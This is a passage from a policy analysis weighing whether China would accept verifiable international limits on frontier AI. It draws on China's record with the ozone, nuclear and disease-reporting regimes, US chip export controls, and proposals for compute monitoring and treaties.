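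Beijing has also refused to limit its nuclear arsenal. Public estimates put it at roughly 600 warheads and growing, while the United States and Russia have several thousand each. When the first Trump administration proposed three-way talks in 2020, a senior Chinese diplomat said China would gladly join if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. In July 2024, China suspended arms control talks with Washington over weapons sales to Taiwan. The suspension clearly fails the test of whether Beijing keeps safety contacts open when relations sour, and it makes the mild encouragement from Shenzhen look weaker.

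China objects to some outside checks but accepts inspectors under some arms treaties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, international inspectors visit chemical plants in China as they do in the United States. China seems more willing to accept inspections when a treaty bans a weapon for everyone than when limits could leave it permanently behind other countries.

### Disease reporting

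SARS, a dangerous new respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. Chinese officials told the World Health Organization (WHO) little about it until February 2003 and concealed cases in Beijing until April. The government then dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor, and built an online system that let hospitals report directly to national officials.

Governments also revised the international health regulations in 2005. A country must now notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak might become an international emergency, and the WHO can ask countries about outbreaks it hears of from other sources. China accepted these rules, and it was much more open about a new strain of bird flu in 2013.

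The improvement did not last. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, the WHO learned of it from a public notice by the city's health authorities. Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020 without official permission, and officials did not confirm that it was spreading between people until 20 January. An international team that visited a year later struggled to get raw data on early patients. In July 2021 China rejected a plan for further research that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. WHO advisers said in 2025 that China still had not supplied much of the information they requested.

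China was the first country hit by COVID-19, so it had as strong an interest as any country in stopping the outbreak. But local officials had reason to fear the consequences of reporting bad news, and national leaders later had reason to fear blame. The shared interest in preventing harm was not enough to make either group open with foreigners.

The planned US-China incident channel would face the same problem if companies or local officials expected punishment for reporting failures. Other countries can detect a virus once patients fall ill outside China, but they might never learn of a serious failure that stayed inside a Chinese AI laboratory.

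### Where AI resembles these cases

| Case | Did China suffer the harm? | Was it behind? | Did others pay it or ease the terms? | Could outsiders detect cheating? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes | Yes | Both | Yes, after several years | Joined and mostly complied |
| Climate | Yes | Yes, at first | Eased the terms | Partly | Joined, with targets it sets itself |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, potentially | Yes | Eased them on non-proliferation | Partly for tests, less for warheads | Joined some treaties; refuses limits on its arsenal |
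| Disease reporting | Yes, severely | Not relevant | No | Partly, once a disease spread | Accepted the rules; broke with openness under pressure |
| Frontier AI | Potentially | Yes, by months | Not yet | Only partly at present | Undecided |

China could suffer the harm in all four cases, so the risk of harm alone doesn't explain why it accepted strict limits in one case and refused them in another. This fits the earlier finding that cross-border harm gives Beijing a reason to negotiate but not necessarily a reason to restrain itself. Four cases are too few to show how much each of the other features mattered, especially since nearly all of them were favourable in the ozone case.

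A dispute under the ozone treaty gives a slightly better comparison. In 1992 the treaty's members extended its controls to methyl bromide, a pesticide that Chinese farmers used widely. When Zhao and Ortolano wrote, China had still not ratified that amendment or any later one, mainly because it had no commercially viable substitute. The environment agency wanted to ratify, but the agriculture ministry and the tobacco monopoly were opposed. China has since ratified these amendments, but it had accepted limits on CFCs much sooner under the same treaty, which suggests that the cost of giving up a product matters a great deal.

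Frontier AI has no cheap substitute, whereas a manufacturer that replaces CFCs can still sell refrigerators. *China's growing halogenated gas emissions and banks over 1980‒2024* reports that China's total emissions of CFCs and related gases, including those from its exports, rose above 800,000 tonnes in 2024 while the damage they did to ozone fell. Chinese industry had largely switched to other chemicals and kept making the same products. A developer that must stop at a certain level of capability has no equivalent to switch to, and its customers may go to a competitor.

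AI is also a source of economic and military power, which CFCs never were, so being behind affects China's position differently. In the ozone talks, being behind helped China claim aid and extra time, but in nuclear arms control it made limits look like a way to preserve the American lead. Chinese complaints about chip controls suggest that Beijing would view a general cap on AI as it viewed nuclear limits.

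Payment would probably do less to win China's cooperation on AI than it did on ozone. The Multilateral Fund had approved about $4.5 billion for all developing countries by 2025, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. That was enough, over more than three decades, to help replace some industrial chemicals, but a similar sum would be far too small to compensate China for giving up a leading position in AI, even if the United States were willing to contribute.

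Violations of AI rules would also be harder to detect, because training a model doesn't release a distinctive gas that can be measured abroad, as CFC-11 was on a Japanese island. Even with a gas to measure, about five years passed between the start of the illegal CFC-11 emissions and the first public report. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay, but China trails the United States in AI by only months, so a secret programme that ran for five years could change which country led. A government that feared this would want much faster detection than the ozone treaty provided.

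AI training would be easier to police than ozone-depleting chemicals in one respect. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that only a few companies can do it, whereas Beijing had to police more than 1,000 small foam makers. If China's leaders decided to enforce a limit on training, they would know which companies to watch. That advantage disappears once a company publishes a model's weights, because its users are then as scattered as the foam makers were.

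Some narrower AI rules are more like the ozone treaty. For example, a company could still sell a chatbot that had to refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen. Based on its past behaviour, Beijing would be more likely to accept such a rule than a cap on capability, particularly if the rule was clear, applied equally to American companies and came with help for developers that lacked the expertise to comply.

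## What terms would China want, and could compliance be checked?

China doesn't appear to have published terms for a binding AI agreement. Its statements on AI governance and chips suggest it would likely want an equal right to develop AI, relief from American export controls, a role for the United Nations, respect for its sovereignty, and no freeze that left the United States permanently ahead.

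The equal right to develop AI has the clearest basis, because China claimed it for every country in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. China would find it hard to drop a principle that wins it support among WAICO's members. It seems more flexible on the UN condition, since it has already agreed to bilateral talks with the United States. It might accept a bilateral deal that other states could join later.

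China asked for respect for sovereignty in its 2025 Action Plan on AI, but it is harder to say what that would rule out. Its Commerce Ministry has since applied the idea to chips, threatening countermeasures in November 2026 to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). If sovereignty covers access to rented computers abroad, Chinese officials could cite it against almost any inspection. But China already admits chemical weapons inspectors, so it doesn't reject all inspections on those grounds.

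The objection to a freeze is the most speculative of the five. It is inferred from the claim to an equal right and from Beijing's refusal to accept nuclear limits that would leave it behind.

### The chip restrictions of November 2026

Of China's conditions, Washington has the most to offer on export controls. The United States bans sales of its best AI chips to China, but until recently Chinese companies could still rent computing power they couldn't buy. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that DeepSeek could legally train a model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's machines.

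On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to narrow this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already in a foreign data centre if it starts using them for Chinese customers. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence because American officials see a higher risk of diversion there, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

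China could lose a lot if Washington enforces this. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said the United States had overstretched the concept of national security, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Xi had made the same complaint in Shanghai in July.

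But China did not retaliate immediately. On 24 November it extended a pause on its ban on selling gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce, while retaining "a re-escalation switch". VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the extension lasts only until 27 January, about two weeks after the truce expires, and that Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods the day after China announced the extension.

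In principle, the new rule gives Washington more to trade, since China now has more to gain from relief, but it may also have made a trade harder. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research thinks AI safety talks have probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips that a customer allegedly diverted to China. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, she says Beijing sees infighting in Washington and doesn't know whom to talk to. She also thinks Trump can deliver less of what he promises now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. A bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment is also before Congress, and Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit calls such measures "a pretty big red line for China". Beijing might therefore doubt an American offer of relief even if Trump made it sincerely.

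### Does being behind make limits more attractive?

A country that trails in AI has reason to want the leader to slow down, but also to fear a rule that keeps it behind. Which concern matters more depends on where the rule sets the limit.

| Type of limit | Effect on the American lead | Likely appeal to China |
|---|---|---|
| Each country stops at its current level | Preserves it | Low |
| A common ceiling above both countries' current level | Lets China catch up once American companies reach the ceiling | High |
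| A common ceiling below both countries' current level | Stops it growing, though American companies keep their better existing models | Mixed |

Washington would probably rank the top two rows in the opposite order. American companies would also reach a common ceiling months before Chinese companies, so the United States would be giving up its current lead in return for a Chinese promise to stop later.

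China's answer also depends on whether it expects the gap to close. McGuire argues that export controls hurt more over time, because each new generation of frontier models needs more chips. He points out that DeepSeek, Alibaba and China's national leaders say they are short of computing power. If Chinese leaders expect the shortage to get worse, they have reason to seek a common ceiling before they fall further behind.

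They could easily reach the opposite conclusion. McGuire's host, Sebastian Mallaby, put the gap at three to six months and doubted that it mattered much, since a country can make up for it by adopting AI faster. A government that sees itself as six months behind may well believe it can catch up, and would then have little reason to sign an agreement that stops it from trying. McGuire thinks a lead of 18 to 24 months would be too large to make up through faster adoption. But the United States would be much less willing to give up a lead that large.

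The best time for a deal may therefore be when the gap is small, even though China would then be tempted to keep going. Neither country would have to give up much of a lead or accept being far behind permanently. Both would still want proof that the other had stopped.

### How could each side check the other?

Researchers have proposed many ways to check compliance with limits on AI. Most rely on the need for thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model. The table groups the main proposals by what they would reveal and what both governments would have to allow.

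| Method | What it could detect | Access China and the United States would grant | Does it exist yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring large data centres and chips | Gaps between a country's list and other evidence | Companies report to their government, which shares the list with its rival | Only in pieces, under national rules |
| Observing from outside | Large building sites, heavy power use, chip shipments | None, beyond a promise not to interfere | Yes |
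| Inspecting sites | Missing or undeclared chips | Foreign inspectors and cameras inside data centres | The methods do, but no AI inspectorate does |
| Recording what chips do | Training runs above an agreed limit | Monitoring devices in or beside the chips, and a secure place to check the records | Mostly not |
| Protecting sources inside organisations | Secret projects, false declarations, banned research | Staff can speak to inspectors without punishment | Yes in other fields, but not for an AI agreement |

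Declarations give inspectors something to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips, because a secret data centre may be hard to find but only a few companies make advanced chips. Those companies include China's SMIC, so Beijing would have to declare what its own factories produce.

Governments have begun to collect some of this information for other purposes. Under the November rule, American exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. This overlap could complicate negotiations, because a list of every large group of chips in China would help American officials enforce export controls as well as helping inspectors.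 Beijing would probably refuse to hand over such a list while those controls remained in force.

**Outside observation** is the easiest method to accept because neither country needs the other's permission. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, from SALT I to New START, banned each side from interfering with the other's monitoring. An AI agreement could do the same. But a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are computing, so Baker and colleagues treat such images only as a supplement. They have more confidence in intelligence agencies, which can also use human sources and intercepted communications. Other countries can't easily check an agency's claims, though, so an American accusation based on secret evidence might persuade nobody in Beijing.

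**Inspectors** would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to detect any removals. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a strong precedent. Its members, including China and the United States, must admit inspectors to any facility at short notice if another member demands it. No member has ever made such a demand, though, so China's acceptance of the rule is less reassuring than it seems. Routine visits to chemical plants are better evidence, but a chemical plant is much less sensitive than a computer holding the weights of a country's best AI model.

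**Records of chip use** would show what the chips have been doing, which counting them can't. The basic method resembles an audit. A data centre logs its work, and inspectors confirm as much of the log as they can, then check whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a forbidden training run.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁴ computing operations or more, and each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half of an H100's peak. A forbidden run would take about 556,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Confirming 95% of the log would leave 360,000 chip-hours unexplained, too few for a forbidden run that month, but confirming only 90% would leave 720,000, which is enough. To rule out a violation, inspectors would need to account for over 92% of the chip time and carry the unexplained hours over to the next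 month.

Inspectors could check entries in the log by repeating a sample of the recorded work on computers that both countries trust. Security features inside the chips could also record the chips' activity, or separate devices could measure power use and the data passing between chips. Baker and colleagues think features inside the chips could eventually leave the least room for error, while some separate devices could work with chips already in use.

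Most of this equipment is unfinished. China would have reason to distrust a recording device inside a chip designed in America, as would the United States if the chip were made by Huawei. The sites where inspectors repeat the work would also need protection from theft, because a single site might hold both countries' most valuable code.

The same technology could support a less ambitious rule. If both countries agreed to test whether new models could help with biological weapons, an inspector would need to confirm that the released model was the one tested. Some existing chips have secure areas that can be set to run only software both sides have approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that basic versions of this technology would be available soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a determined government.

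**People inside organisations** may notice things that equipment can't. Scher describes secure channels for whistleblowers, possibly with rewards and a promise of asylum for their families. The US financial regulator's whistleblower programme has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty can interview staff at the sites they visit. Relying on insiders needs no new technology, but Baker and colleagues say its effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

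It would also require a big change in both countries, because an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret military project could expect prosecution in either one. Even if Beijing promised immunity, many Chinese engineers would probably doubt it, especially after seeing what happened to people who spoke up early about COVID-19.

Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the verification methods they studied need years of research before they can be used. Until then, physical access can often make up for missing technology, since an inspector who can walk into a data centre doesn't need chips with built-in monitoring. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely heavily on foreign inspectors, which Beijing would find most intrusive, while a less intrusive agreement would have to wait for equipment that engineers haven't finished.

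### What MIRI's draft agreement would require

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is one of the most detailed proposals for halting the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and start as the only members of its executive council.

Coalition members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Existing AI applications could continue. The 10²⁴ ceiling is low by current standards. DeepSeek's R1 model from early 2025 took about four times as much computing, and the threshold in China's draft export controls of October 2026 is a hundred times the ceiling.

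Members would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, on the assumptions in the audit example, would need about four years to reach the ceiling. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices to do some of the inspectors' work.

Limits on chips would not be enough, because researchers also find ways to get more from the same computing power. According to Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft, researchers used less computing power than that of eight H100s to develop about half of the new techniques in two leading models. The draft would therefore ban some AI research as well. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people could do such research, which is few enough for inspectors to focus on. He guesses that criminal penalties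 would cut the total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls this figure speculative.

The draft would meet some of China's likely conditions. China would have equal status with the United States at the top of the organisation. The ceiling would apply to both countries, and MIRI lists the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of its plan. These are substantial gains for China, whose government complains of American dominance.

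In return, Beijing would have to stop its companies from training new frontier models, criminalize some research, reveal where its chips are and let foreigners stay near them. It would also have to help impose the same limits on other countries, by sanctions if necessary and in extreme cases by disrupting their projects. Enforcing those limits would be hard to reconcile with the equal right to develop AI that Chinese diplomats promise to poorer countries. A two-member council would also look a lot like the "small clubs" that China complains about at the UN.

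China's leaders would probably accept these terms only if they thought superintelligence was likely to destroy their own country, and there is little evidence that they do. MIRI says no country yet has the political will for such an agreement. It proposes reaching the full agreement in stages, but the later stages would still require China to give up frontier AI development.

### Would a treaty work inside China?

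If China signed, officials would then have to enforce the rules. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, shows how difficult this could be. It would start with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would license large models, and could shut down training runs or dissolve companies that broke the rules.

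An independent regulator is unrealistic in China, where the Communist Party directs the government. A Chinese regulator could be strict with an AI company while the leadership supported strict enforcement, but would find it hard to resist if the leadership changed its mind. Local officials could also put pressure on the regulator, since they benefit from the investment and prestige that a successful AI laboratory brings to their city and may want to protect it. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, and enforcement improved only after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. China's ozone programme had similar trouble with local enforcement.

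Beijing's incentives could also change. China still depends on foreign chips and markets, so other countries can punish it for breaking an agreement. That threat will weaken as China's chip industry improves. China might therefore comply with a treaty for the first few years and then have much less reason to do so. ControlAI's proposal addresses this danger only in a later phase.

A treaty with China is still possible, but these obstacles affect how negotiators should write it. They could ask for competent regulators and outside checks instead of political independence. In China's civil nuclear industry, international inspectors already work alongside Chinese agencies that answer to the Party. Negotiators could also insist that central officials inspect AI companies directly, and they could offer local officials training and equipment. Benefits such as access to chips should begin early and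 continue only while China complies.

The United States has a similar problem. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed chip restrictions on a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If diplomacy might lead American officials to delay a rule they strongly support, China can reasonably ask how firmly they would enforce a treaty against OpenAI or Google.

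### AI safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. Under the approach he calls AI safety in parallel, each country would reduce the risks from its own AI to protect its own people, whatever the other does. Each country would make the most important decisions domestically, and talks would help each side make its systems safer and understand what the other was doing.

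Sheehan wants officials and experts to share warnings about new threats and methods for testing dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or escaping human control. Sharing test methods needs care because explaining how to test for an ability can also help someone build it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to weigh how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. For example, if it would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its rivals to use it. Where the details are too risky to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

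Each side could learn from the other. American researchers have more experience with the safety of frontier models, while Chinese officials have run a large system for registering and testing AI services. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from how Chinese regulators work with technical experts and update their rules, though he doesn't want it to copy China's controls on speech.

His approach does not require the governments to trust each other. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can't simply believe them. But he argues that over several meetings, each side can often tell whether the other has thought hard about a risk and worked on protections. An official who can explain which tests failed and why is more convincing than one who repeats a slogan. Without such contact, each government is likely to assume that the other is ignoring safety,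 which gives it another reason to race.

This seems much closer to what China has already accepted than MIRI's draft does. Neither country would have to stop developing AI or admit inspectors, and no treaty would lock in the American lead. But when each country does only what already serves its own interests, neither has to count the harm it might cause abroad, which is the problem in the worked example. Better information might persuade a government that its own risk is higher than it thought, but it wouldn't give that government a reason to accept a loss for its neighbour's sake.

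### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

Sheehan firmly opposes offering China looser export controls in exchange for more work on safety. He argues that AI safety is a complicated problem that keeps changing, so progress depends on people who really want to solve it. A government that treated safety as a concession would do the work half-heartedly. He says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only a bargain over chips.

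His argument is convincing for open-ended work such as research and testing. An official can hold meetings and publish reports for years without making any model safer, and it would be hard for the other side to prove bad faith. If Washington offered something in return for such promises, China would also have an incentive to hold back safety measures it might otherwise have taken on its own.

The argument is weaker for limits that inspectors can measure. If a data centre's owner agrees not to train models above a certain size, the owner's sincerity matters less than whether the chip records are consistent with that limit. China's history with the ozone treaty also supports a bargain, because payments tied to results gave China a reason to keep complying.

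Export controls could work in a similar way. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how exported chips were used, they might not need to ban sales to whole countries. The November rule already works through licences, so Washington could in principle approve a data centre for Chinese customers on condition that it accepted monitoring. Chinese companies would get computing power in exchange for giving American officials information they now lack. Such a deal would also test China's motives, since allowing close monitoring of its own companies would show more commitment than speeches do.

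Chips sold to China in exchange for safety commitments could help it build more powerful AI. McGuire thought that planned sales of one Nvidia chip, the H200, could probably match China's entire domestic output for a year. He also warned that if Washington later stopped exports, the move would take a few years to have much effect. Rented computing power is easier to withdraw because the owner can switch it off, as long as the owner knows who the customer is. If Washington makes such a trade, it would therefore be safer to start by renting out computing power than by selling chips.

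Either kind of trade would face strong opposition in Congress, and China might not want to depend on a service that an American official could cut off. Beijing has already shown some reluctance to buy the H200 for that reason. Sheehan's approach avoids these problems because neither side would have to compensate the other.

Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus that might come later, and concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient" depending on how AI develops. If so, he says, governments will need to adapt quickly. Within a few weeks they could arrange more meetings, but they could not develop reliable chip monitoring. Governments that start with parallel safety would therefore still need to fund verification research now, including joint trials at a few data centres, if they want the option of a stricter agreement later.
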